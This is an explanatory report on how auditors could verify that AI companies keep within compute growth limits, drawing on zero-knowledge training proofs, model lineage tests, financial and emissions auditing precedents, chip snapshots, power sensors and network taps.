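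The largest model compared in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) has 13 billion parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proved one training step for that model in about 250 seconds, but it covers only a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them.

A company can prove a fact about the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the company commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses a test text, and the company proves the checkpoint's loss on that text. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took under half a second. This could help with auditing a limit on loss, since a company could prove its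 figure without handing over the weights. The method can also show that one checkpoint scores better than another, but not that one descends from the other.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want proofs of training that work at frontier scale and in the chips' own arithmetic. Before the run, the company would commit to the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, while a device on the network recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor could then pick any step and ask for a proof that the declared procedure produced its results.

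The proof would check a random sample of each result. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will miss them all about once in 10²⁰ tries. But by the proposal's estimates, proving one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so an auditor could ask for proofs of only a few steps. The training run itself would cost only an estimated 2% to 10% more.

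One part of the design could enforce a limit on computing as the run went along. Each proof would carry a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

where f(t) is the FLOP used in step t and F_max is a ceiling that the company committed to at the start. If the total for a new model began at its parent's verified figure instead of zero, F would be its cumulative compute.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment is about 36 months away, in mid-2029. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the stage that works out how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The first version would also exclude mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres,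 which cover much of current frontier practice.

Any test that demands an exact match also needs a rule for accidental errors, because chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of 10 million chip-hours, and warn that a company could disguise deliberate changes as accidental errors.

### Looking for parents that the record leaves out

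Reruns and proofs start from what the company declared. To find an undeclared parent, the auditor can compare the finished model with possible parents, but the distance between their weights is an unreliable sign of shared lineage. In Jia and colleagues' full rerun of ResNet-20, two models with the same starting weights and the same data ended up almost as far apart as unrelated models.

The order of the units inside the network can be more informative. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no particular correspondence to unit 17 in a model that started from separate random weights, but if the second model continued from the first, its unit 17 began as a copy of the first model's unit 17.

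The auditor calculates the average similarity between matching units in the two models, then shuffles the units of one model and recalculates it, say 999 times. If the models are independent, the original order has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than every shuffle. But if the auditor tests 500 candidate parents, an honest company would have about a 39% chance of at least one false match. Using a million shuffles per candidate, and still requiring the original order to outscore all of them, would reduce that chance to about 0.05%.

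A company could defeat the simple version by shuffling the units itself before the audit. To counter this, the auditor could first pair up the most similar units, but this finds some resemblance between any two models, so the error rate above would no longer apply. The test also requires the candidate's weights. An auditor can demand a company's own old checkpoints and download open-weight models, but cannot get a rival's secret model.

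Without the weights, the auditor can compare only what the models produce. Unusual answers or mistakes that two models share may suggest a common origin, but they could also come from training on the same public data. This comparison is therefore better for choosing which records to examine than for proving a breach.

### Why distillation is the hardest link to establish

Distillation copies no weights, so the shuffling test can't detect it. The student model learns from the teacher's text, and tests of training data have trouble detecting text that the company doesn't declare. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one stretch of a GPT-2 training run, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memorisation test missed both, because an auditor can't test for passages without knowing what they are. But the extra data caused a visible jump in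 the weights, and rerunning the stretch exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount added to a few stretches would go undetected.

Even an exact rerun of every training step can confirm only that a file of worked solutions was used, not who wrote it, because the file has the same hash whether it came from a person or a stronger model. If a stronger model wrote the solutions and the company labels them as human work, every step will still match, and the lineage record will omit that model.

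The auditor could measure the student's loss on text that the suspected teacher wrote. Liang and colleagues' method lets a company prove its model's loss on a chosen passage, and they note that an unusually low loss is a common sign of memorisation. The teacher's owner could supply unpublished outputs for this test after the student's developer had committed to its weights. A low loss would be some evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's outputs, though some text is easy to predict. A normal loss would not rule this out, because a student can learn from a teacher's answers without memorising them.

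Records of how the text was generated would be better evidence. When a company distils its own model, the compute ledger should list the job that generated the text and note that the text was used in training. When another company owns the teacher, that company's logs may show which account received the outputs. An auditor with both the logs and the student's full dataset could search for matches. Hashes would find only exact copies, so the auditor would also have to compare the texts themselves. A match would show that the dataset contained the teacher's text, but not necessarily that the student's developer got it directly from the teacher, because the text might have come from a purchased dataset or a public website.

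That difference matters only for some rules. Someone enforcing a ban on distillation may need to know who obtained the text and how. A cumulative compute rule could count the teacher whenever its text made up a large enough part of the data, however the text got there.

| Kind of link | Best test | What the test needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared continued training or fine-tuning | Rerun the join to the parent and a random sample of stretches | Checkpoints, data, code and suitable chips | Small additions to stretches outside the sample |
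| Undeclared starting weights | Check that the declared start was random, then run the shuffling test on possible parents | The first checkpoint and the candidates' weights | A parent whose weights the auditor can't get |
| Merging or conversion to a smaller number format | Repeat the calculation | The parents' weights and the recipe | How the company made the parents |
| Distillation or synthetic data | Search the training data for the teacher's recorded outputs | The full dataset and the teacher's logs | The source of heavily edited text, or who first obtained it |
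| Grading by another model | Score a sample of attempts again with the declared grader | The attempts, their scores and the grader | Whether another model chose which attempts to keep |
| Writing code or planning experiments | Follow the links between jobs in the ledger | A complete ledger | Help from a model running outside the ledger |

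## Establishing the first figure and carrying it forward

Under a chained limit, the auditor has to compare the first audited year with a year that nobody audited. Suppose a company used 100 units of computing in that earlier year but recorded 110, and the rule allows growth of 58% a year. The ceiling for the first audited year is then 1.58 × 110 = 173.8 units instead of 158. If the company grows to the limit, its ceiling a year later is 274.6 units instead of 249.6.

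The company's actual growth is 73.8% in the first year and 58% in each later one, so it stays 10% above the intended path, or about two and a half months ahead of it. The error shrinks only if the company leaves some of its allowance unused. If it uses 150 units in the first audited year, the next ceiling is 237 whichever opening figure the auditor accepted.

The same percentage error every year does not distort measured growth. If the company's records also overstated the first audited year by 10%, a recorded 173.8 units would mean actual use of 158. Growth is distorted when a company estimates its opening figure one way and then measures later years more accurately with a ledger.

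### How financial auditors treat opening balances

Financial auditors face a similar problem whenever they take on a new client. The opening balances, which include what the company owns and owes at the start of the year, come from accounts that another firm audited or that nobody audited. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, is the Irish version of the international rule on opening balances. It requires the auditor to check that last year's closing figures were carried forward correctly and that the company applied its accounting policies consistently. The auditor must also do at least one of the following: review the earlier auditor's working papers, look for evidence in the current year's audit, or run tests specifically on the opening balances.

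Evidence from the current year supports some opening figures better than others. When a customer pays an old bill in February, the payment helps show that the company was owed the money on 1 January. But a warehouse stock count in December reveals little about what was there in January. One remedy is for the auditor to watch a stock count now and work back to the opening quantity.

If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor must qualify the opinion (approve the accounts except for a stated matter) or disclaim it (give no opinion). In one of IAASA's model reports, the auditor started in June, too late to see the opening stock count. The auditor approves the company's financial position at the end of the year but qualifies the opinion on its profit, because opening stock is used to calculate it.

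A growth audit could end the same way, with an approved total for the year and a qualified opinion on the growth rate. In ordinary accounts, a sound year-end count usually keeps the problem from carrying into the next year. Under a chained limit, the next year also starts from a verified figure, but that figure may be too high because an overstated opening figure raised the limit.

A new auditor's access to the previous auditor's papers depends on the country. Irish rules require the outgoing auditor to give the new one all relevant information. *Significance of auditing opening balances* explains that professional rules in India forbid this, so the new auditor has to rebuild the opening position from the client's records and signed accounts. The first compute audit will have no earlier papers to use. For later audits, the Irish rule would suit a growth-rate limit better, because without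 it every change of auditor could call the first figure into question again.

### What survives from before the ledger

Nobody has yet applied this standard to computing, but an AI company would probably have four kinds of older evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours the company paid for, which the provider can confirm | The company may have left reserved hours idle |
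| Logs from the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs | Chip-hours each job used | The company may have kept only recent logs |
| Chip purchases | The most that the company's own chips could have done | Chips may have waited months for power, or worked for someone else |
| Stored checkpoints | That a training run took place, and roughly its minimum size | Deleted checkpoints leave no sign of failed runs |

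An honest company could arrive at 110 by adding up the compute it had available, say 80 units covered by invoices and another 30 that its own chips could have supplied. If scheduler logs survive for the last three months and show the chips were busy 91% of the time, the auditor could apply that rate to the whole year and get 100. But if the chips were busy only 80% of the time in the first nine months, the true figure is about 91. Any job that ran over New Year also has to be split at midnight, or the same hours could count in both years.

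Counting chips today gives little information about how many there were last year. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre, based on a September 2026 post by Elon Musk. A prospectus from June had given 220,000. An auditor who counted the chips in autumn would have to work backwards through every delivery to find the number in use on the opening date.

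Outside estimates can test whether an opening figure is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five leading developers and draws on power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' work. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the estimates for these developers as more tentative than Epoch's standard data. The estimates also measure the chips available, not the hours used. Together with published loss curves, they might reveal an opening figure that is twice the true amount, but probably not one that is 10% too high.

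When the evidence supports a range of opening figures, the rule needs a default. Choosing the highest is generous to the company, as with borderline research work. Choosing the lowest would give companies a reason to find their old logs, but it would also penalise a company that had deleted them for ordinary reasons. If that company's opening figure were 91 units instead of 100, its first ceiling would be 143.8 units instead of 158.

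### North Korea's missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have had to reconstruct past production from physical traces. In May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report on its nuclear material. Inspectors then began checking whether the report was correct and complete, and sampled the declared plutonium and the waste solutions from making it, according to an IAEA document. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

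If that was true, the plutonium and the waste should have matched. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that they did not. An account on a United Nations website adds that the agency's analyses indicated several operations, which meant that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. But the inspectors couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), which also used information from intelligence agencies, put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms, or 60 to 130 times the declared amount.

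Computing leaves fewer traces than plutonium production. If an auditor found an old checkpoint that wasn't in the company's records, it would show that a run took place, much as North Korea's waste revealed undeclared plutonium. But chip-hours leave no residue, and anyone can delete a file. Such traces can also only raise an estimate. That helped with North Korea, which had declared too little, but the greater danger under a chained limit is an opening figure that is too high. To lower that figure, the auditor needs evidence of what the company could not have done, such as delivery dates showing that its chips arrived too late for the computing it claims.

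### Joining an estimate to measured years

The simplest remedy is to audit the opening year instead of estimating it. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Corporate Standard*, a rulebook for company emissions from the business group WBCSD and its partners, has each company compare its emissions with those of a base year, which must have verifiable data. A growth-rate limit could likewise require a year of audited ledgers before the first ceiling applies, though no limit would apply during that year.

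If the limit can't wait, the auditor could borrow the overlap technique from emissions inventories. Inventory compilers use it when a new method needs data that don't exist for the early years. They apply both methods to the years where they can, then use the ratio between the results to adjust the older figures. Dore and Goodwin (2019), in *Time series consistency*, adapt the technique from the guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC):

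y₀ = x₀ × average of (yᵢ ÷ xᵢ)

Here x₀ is the old method's figure for the early year and y₀ is the adjusted one. For each year of overlap, xᵢ is the old method's result and yᵢ is the new method's. In Dore and Goodwin's example, the new method gives 0.93 times the old result on average, so an early figure of 4,000 becomes 3,720.

For the company with 110 recorded units, the auditor would calculate the first ledger year twice, once from the ledger and once from invoices and chip capacity. If the ledger gives 150 and the older method gives 165, the ratio is 0.909, and multiplying 110 by it gives an opening figure of 100. This works only if the company left the same share of its chips idle in both years. The auditor also wouldn't know the full-year ratio until the year was over, so the first ceiling would have to be provisional.

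### A new conversion ratio

Changing how the rule converts chips into a common unit creates the same kind of break. Epoch AI counts Google's TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s because it can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations at peak speed. A rule-maker might later find a better ratio. Suppose the newer chip in the June ledger counted as 2 H100s and now counts as 2.5.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
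|---|---|---|---|
| H100 hours (millions) | 70 | 70 | 0% |
| Newer chip's hours (millions) | 15 | 42 | 180% |
| Total with a ratio of 2 | 100 | 154 | 54% |
| Total with a ratio of 2.5 | 107.5 | 175 | 63% |

With the old ratio, the company is within its ceiling of 158. Comparing the new total of 175 with that ceiling would mix two methods. The IPCC's *Time Series Consistency and Recalculations* recommends recalculating every year with the new method where the data allow, which is easy if the ledger keeps hours by chip type. Year 1 then becomes 107.5 and the ceiling becomes 169.9. The new total is still over the ceiling because the new ratio gives more weight to the chips the company has been adding.

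If the records for year 1 held only the total of 100, the auditor would have to use the overlap technique. The ratio in year 2 is 175 ÷ 154 = 1.136, which raises the year 1 figure to 113.6 and the ceiling to 179.5. The company now wrongly passes, because newer chips did a smaller share of the work in year 1 than in year 2. Dore and Goodwin warn that a single year of overlap can bias the result and can't reveal a trend. Monthly ratios would probably have shown a rise in this case.

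A chained limit compares only neighbouring years, so the solution is easier. The auditor can calculate year 2 both ways, compare 154 with the year before, and use 175 as the base for the year after. Nobody has to restate year 1, and the company doesn't fail because of a ratio that the rule-maker adopted after the company had bought the chips.

The *Corporate Standard* does not allow recalculation for a real change in emissions, such as one caused by switching fuels. By the same logic, a company that installs faster chips has grown, and it has reason to restate earlier figures only if the method of counting the same chips changes.

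### When two companies merge

Under the *Corporate Standard*, a company must also recalculate its base year after a significant merger, acquisition or sale. In the standard's example, a company called Gamma emits 50 tonnes of CO₂ in its base year and 60 the next. It then buys a plant, which takes its total to 80. The plant emitted 15 tonnes in Gamma's base year, so Gamma raises its base to 65, because the purchase only moved those emissions from one company to another. Measured against the new base, Gamma's emissions have grown by 23% instead of 60%.

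Suppose two AI companies used 100 and 40 units of compute last year and merge on 1 January. If they had stayed separate, their ceilings would have been 158 and 63.2. If the merged company kept the larger firm's opening figure, its ceiling for all its compute would be 158. If its opening figure is recalculated as 140, its ceiling is 221.2, the sum of the two separate ceilings.

After a sale, the sold business's share must be subtracted from the base. If the merged company later sold the smaller business but kept a base of 140, it could expand its remaining 100 units by 121% in a year. When a deal closes partway through a year, the *Corporate Standard* calls for recalculating the whole year, which avoids a second adjustment the next year. It adds nothing to the base for a facility that did not exist in the base year, so buying a start-up founded this year would bring no extra allowance. Buying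 an older company that nobody had audited would give auditors a new opening figure to test.

A tonne of CO₂ has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, but the effect of compute can depend on which company holds it. The merged AI company could put all 221.2 units into one project, whereas the larger firm alone could have used at most 158. If the purpose is to slow the largest projects, the rule-maker could limit each company's largest run instead. The merged company's base would then be the larger of the two firms' biggest runs, not their sum.

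The *Corporate Standard* lets each company decide how large a change must be to count as significant. One programme it cites, the California Climate Action Registry, set the threshold at 10% of base-year emissions and counted small changes cumulatively. That would be too loose for a chained limit, because a 9% error in the opening figure could remain in every later ceiling. The standard is now under revision, and in an indicative poll by the GHG Protocol (2025), a majority favoured requiring every company to set a threshold, but respondents were split on whether the threshold had to be a number.

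### When the history changes

China's coal statistics show how large a restatement can be. In 2015, China raised its official coal consumption figures for every year since 2000. Dialogue Earth's *China’s coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016) puts the increase for 2013 at almost 600 million tonnes, or 16%. Rappler reported that the 2012 figure rose from 3.53 billion to 4.12 billion tons. Anyone who mistook those two numbers for figures from different years would have calculated 17% growth, all of it due to the restatement.

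The main cause was a national economic census. Large companies reported their energy use throughout the year, but the statistics bureau estimated the rest from samples. Every five years, a census gave it a fuller count. NRDC, an environmental group, cites an analysis that traced most of the missing coal to small illegal mines. An earlier warning sign was the growth of the "statistical error" entry in China's coal balance, from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012. An equivalent sign in a compute ledger would be a growing number of unexplained chip-hours.

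Even the direction of change was uncertain. Preliminary figures showed coal use falling by 2.9% in 2014. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew note in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the International Energy Agency used this figure to estimate a fall of about 1.5% in China's CO₂ emissions. After further revisions, Dialogue Earth's article estimated a rise of 0.5%. China would have met a limit of zero emissions growth on the early figures but not on the revised ones.

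Climate College, at the University of Melbourne, argued that the restatement did not undermine China's climate targets and that emissions estimates based on the new data were within the range of existing studies. A restatement that raises every year's figure by the same percentage leaves growth rates unchanged. But a chained limit is vulnerable when a restatement raises the base figure by 16% and leaves the current year's figure alone, because the ceiling then rises by 16% too.

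Outsiders couldn't check how China had arrived at the new numbers. *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), from the US Energy Information Administration, found no specific explanation in the official publication. The IPCC asks countries that recalculate their emissions to give the old and new estimates, the reason for the change and the method, and to compare the result with what other methods would have produced.

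A change of definition can decide whether someone meets a target. In 2026, China reported that it had cut its carbon intensity, the CO₂ emitted per unit of economic output, by 17.7% over five years, against a goal of 18%. That figure used a new definition, which includes emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making. Under the old definition, the cut would have been 13% to 15%, according to researchers writing in Dialogue Earth. Myllyvirta calculates in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* that the change effectively halves the growth in China's emissions over the period. Publishing figures for the changeover year under both definitions, as in the chip example, would let an auditor separate real growth from the effect of the new definition.

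A chained limit also needs a rule for errors found after a year has closed. Suppose the auditor learns in the second year that the opening figure of 110 should have been 100. The company has already used 173.8 units, which was legal at the time. If the auditor multiplies that figure by 1.58, the next ceiling is 274.6 and the error becomes permanent. If the auditor starts instead from 158, the ceiling that should have applied, the next one is 249.6. The company can then grow by only 44% that year, but it ends the year back on the intended path. The *Corporate Standard* requires companies to treat increases and decreases alike, so by the same principle, a company whose opening figure had been too low would get its missing allowance back.

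## Verifying a period's total against outside evidence

At the end of the year, the auditor has to decide whether to believe the total in the company's ledger. Carbon regulators make the same kind of decision about thousands of power plants and factories every year. Their routine of monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) is a good model for auditing a year's computing, although errors do more harm under a chained limit than in a carbon market.

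### A power plant's year in the EU carbon market

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, large emitters must hand over one allowance for every tonne of CO₂ they release. Before the first year begins, the operator of a gas-fired power plant, for example, writes a monitoring plan that lists the fuels, meters and formulas, and the national authority approves it. The operator needs approval again for any significant change, so it can't wait to see the figures and then pick the method that gives the lowest result.

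The operator meters the gas during the year. If the plant burns 10,000 terajoules and each terajoule releases about 56.1 tonnes of CO₂, it has emitted about 561,000 tonnes. For a plant this size, the rules normally require the annual metered quantity of gas to be accurate to within 1.5%.

The operator's annual report is due by 31 March, and an accredited verifier has to check it first. The operator hires the verifier, but a national accreditation body supervises the verifier's work. The verifier visits the plant, examines the meters' calibration, and compares the readings with other evidence, such as the gas supplier's invoices. The operator must correct every error the verifier finds. The verifier can't approve the report if the remaining errors exceed the materiality limit, which is 2% for plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year and 5% for smaller ones. For this plant, 2% is 11,220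 tonnes.

The operator surrenders 561,000 allowances by 30 September. It would owe a €100 penalty, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it failed to cover, and would still have to surrender the missing allowances. It keeps its records for at least ten years.

| Step | Power plant | AI company under a chained limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approved in advance | Fuels, meters and formulas | Chips covered, conversion ratios and rules for sorting jobs |
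| Measurement | Gas meter | Compute ledger |
| Outside evidence | Gas supplier's invoices | Cloud bills, electricity meters and chip deliveries |
| Materiality limit | 2% or 5% of the year's emissions | Nobody has set one |
| Settlement | Allowances for this year's total | This year's total compared with last year's |

The comparison is weakest at the settlement step. A 2% error in the plant's total changes that year's bill by 2%. Under a chained limit, errors in last year's and this year's totals both affect the result, and this year's error also carries over into next year's ceiling.

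### When the log fails

Meters sometimes break, and a company that could leave the resulting gaps blank would have a reason to let its meters fail. The EU requires operators to fill gaps with conservative estimates. The US Environmental Protection Agency has more detailed rules for power plants with sensors in their chimneys. If a sulphur dioxide monitor has worked at least 95% of the time, the operator can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the readings just before and just after it. For a longer gap, the operator must use that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher. If the monitor has worked only 80% to 90% of the time, the operator must fill every missing hour with the highest value from those 720 hours. Below 80%, the operator must assume the highest concentration the plant could produce.

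The equivalent for a compute ledger would be to count every chip without an entry as doing the restricted work. A short gap in a reliable log could be filled with the average of the surrounding hours, as in the American rule.

Under a chained limit, however, a high estimate also raises next year's allowance, as over-counted research does. Suppose last year's verified total was 100 units and the rule allows 58% growth, so this year's ceiling is 158. This year's log records 155 units, with a gap that could account for up to 6 more. Filling the gap with the high estimate gives 161, which exceeds the ceiling. If 161 also became the base for next year, the next ceiling would be 254.4 units instead of 244.9, and the company would gain from its missing records.

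The rule could avoid this by using 161 to test this year's limit and 155 to set next year's. A gap the company couldn't explain would then count against it in both years. This is harsh on a company whose logging server crashed, so the auditor should accept other evidence of what the chips were doing, such as electricity readings.

### False entries and missing ones

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two parts: verifying that the computing the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation, and that there is no computing the auditor can't see. Baker and colleagues split the second part into checking for undeclared jobs in data centres the auditor knows about and checking for data centres the auditor doesn't know about.

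A company that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to get away with, so strong checks on one do little to make up for weak checks on another. Small violations can also add up. If the auditor would notice 5% of the total hidden in any one place, a company could hide 4% in each of two places. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting each threshold at half the amount that matters overall.

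To check whether entries are true, the auditor samples them from the ledger and looks for evidence of each. This can't reveal a job that was never recorded, so to find missing entries the auditor starts with the evidence and looks for matching entries in the ledger. Financial auditors test sales both ways, tracing some from the accounts to the delivery notes and others from the delivery notes to the accounts.

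### Chips, bills and electricity

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon, partly because computing can be measured, for example through operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. An auditor would still need to get some of those measurements from outside the company.

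The number of chips sets an upper limit on computing. Manufacturers' sales records and a physical count of serial numbers would give a reasonably firm figure. Forecasts are much less reliable. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reports that a *Guardian* investigation based on internal documents put Microsoft's fleet at 2.2 million AI accelerators, half of what experts had predicted.

Cloud bills cover the chips a company rents. The auditor should get them directly from the provider, as financial auditors often do with bank balances, because a company could leave a supplier's invoices out of the records it hands over. Renting under several names is harder to detect. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* defines "compute structuring" as splitting or altering jobs to avoid regulation, and proposes a remedy that relies on what cloud providers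 can observe about their customers' work. Splitting a job between a company's own accounts doesn't lower its yearly total if the auditor knows about all of them, but the auditor could miss an account in another firm's name.

Electricity meters can expose false claims of idle time. In the June ledger described earlier, one research job used 60,000 hours on the company's 200 newer chips. Suppose a newer chip draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.15 when idle. The 200 chips should use about 61,000 kilowatt-hours over the two weeks. If the company recorded the research job as idle time, its ledger would account for only about 10,000.

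Small omissions are much harder to see. Hiding a job of 3,000 hours on the newer chips would make the ledger wrong by only 2,550 kilowatt-hours. If an H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts when busy and 0.1 when idle, that error is about 1% of the electricity used by all 1,200 chips. A meter for the whole building would also include the electricity used by cooling and other equipment, which could easily vary by more than that.

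### Snapshots logged by the chips

The 2023 proposal *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, by Yonadav Shavit, is an early design for a complete system with three parts. First, software built into each chip pauses the chip at random moments, copies the model weights in its memory and stores a hash of them. The moments are random so that the company can't swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. Second, the company keeps a record of every training run and uses it, with partial reruns like those described earlier, to show which run produced each snapshot. Third, governments track chips from the factory onwards so that a company can't build up an unregistered stock.

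Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips. They check that each chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, read its stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. The number of inspections needed for a chance p of catching a forbidden run is roughly

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

where q is the chance that one inspection finds evidence. Take a run of about 10^25 FLOP, spread over a year. By Shavit's figures, it would occupy 314 H100s working at full speed, or 0.31% of a fleet of 100,000. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. That makes q about 0.3%, and a 90% chance of catching the run takes 771 inspections a year. A run of about 10^26 FLOP occupies more chips, so it takes only 60.

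Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This design suits a fixed threshold better than a growth-rate limit. It is meant to catch single runs above a certain size, but it is guaranteed to catch only runs at least twice that size, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run may not yet show a violation. A company could double its research computing through thousands of small experiments without starting a run above the threshold. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so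 some chips would have to be exempt.

The required hardware is also missing. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no sealed log of their use, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the chips' counters. They test a substitute that doesn't rely on the chip's own records. A challenger sends the chip a new problem, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

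An auditor could spot-check idle time by sending puzzles to chips that the ledger lists as idle, which should answer at full speed. However, the puzzles use power and produce heat. Monfared and colleagues also describe the results as heuristic indicators of use, not proof. A slow answer would justify a closer look, but the auditor could not tell from it how many hours the chip had worked.

### Six layers of verification

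Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could eventually show whether parties are complying with an agreement on large-scale AI. They call each kind a layer because any one of them, if complete, is supposed to work alone, with the others as backup.

| Layer | What the auditor could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What code each chip ran | Well-resourced attackers may defeat current versions, and some chips would need replacing |
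| Network taps | What data chips exchanged | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | The auditor has to infer the computing from outside |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Some people lie well |
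| National intelligence | Whatever a government can find by its own means | Other parties can't easily check it |

The last three could start soon because they need little new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, a determined government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Most company audits would not need to withstand a determined government, but several of the same gaps would matter for a growth-rate limit.

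### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues use the term compute accounting for comparing all the computing a cluster did with the jobs declared for it. If those jobs explain nearly all of the computing, little of it could have gone to hidden work. They offer three ways to do this reconciliation.

The simplest is to count the hours when chips were active and work out how many of them the declared jobs needed:

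chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

The training run in the earlier example took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. It ran at 40% utilisation and used 34 million chip-hours. If the auditor assumes 40%, the formula accounts for 33.3 million of those hours. If the auditor assumes 50% because they think a competent company should reach it, the formula accounts for only 26.7 million, and 7.3 million legitimate hours look suspicious.

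Assuming the lower figure creates the opposite risk. A company that achieved 50% but declared 40% would have those 7.3 million hours free for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer a high estimate that engineers can reach in practice, and suggest helping honest companies reach it. The auditor would still have to judge each case, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

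The second way is to multiply the electrical energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. This efficiency varies with the type of calculation, the number format, the chip's clock speed and the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its chips' speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day while training Llama 3. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so chips may perform more operations than the usual formula for training compute includes.

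A company could underreport its work because one power reading may fit several kinds of work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The company says the first server did A and the second did B, for a total of 200 units. In fact, each server did the job it was better at, for a total of 400. The company can show the auditor 100 units of each job and keep the other 200 secret. An auditor could prevent this by rejecting declarations that assign work to servers so inefficiently.

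The third way is to look for a pattern in the signal instead of a total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around a GPU's supply cable to record its current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). Kimpson trained a detector only on the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

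The result depends on the operator being honest during the reference recording. Leaving idle time out of the recording caused constant false alarms, which the auditor would notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the detector could learn to accept training and raise no alarm when it happened later. The auditor would need independent evidence of what the chip was doing during the recording.

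False alarms would also be a problem in a large cluster. The detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 1,200 chips would produce about 46,000 in two weeks. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, and an auditor could require several in a row before acting, but a method for a whole data centre would need a much lower rate. Telling training from inference also wouldn't show whether an AI company had kept to a growth-rate limit. The company may legally train models, and inference includes generating synthetic training data, which could look much the same as serving customers.

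Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors outside the chips are best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Using fewer sensors, such as one per server rack, leads to larger errors. Keeping errors fairly small may require one sensor per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Data has to enter and leave a data centre through a limited number of cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on each one that would hash everything passing through and send only the hashes to the auditor. The company would keep the original data. Later, the auditor could pick any hash and ask the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared jobs could have produced it.

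A company might try to hide messages in parts of the traffic that the checks don't cover, such as unused header fields or the timing of packets. The device would overwrite those fields with random numbers and even out the timing. Neither side could choose the random numbers, because each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. To protect the company from the auditor, a passive optical splitter would give the company a copy of everything the auditor receives, so it could confirm that only hashes were leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

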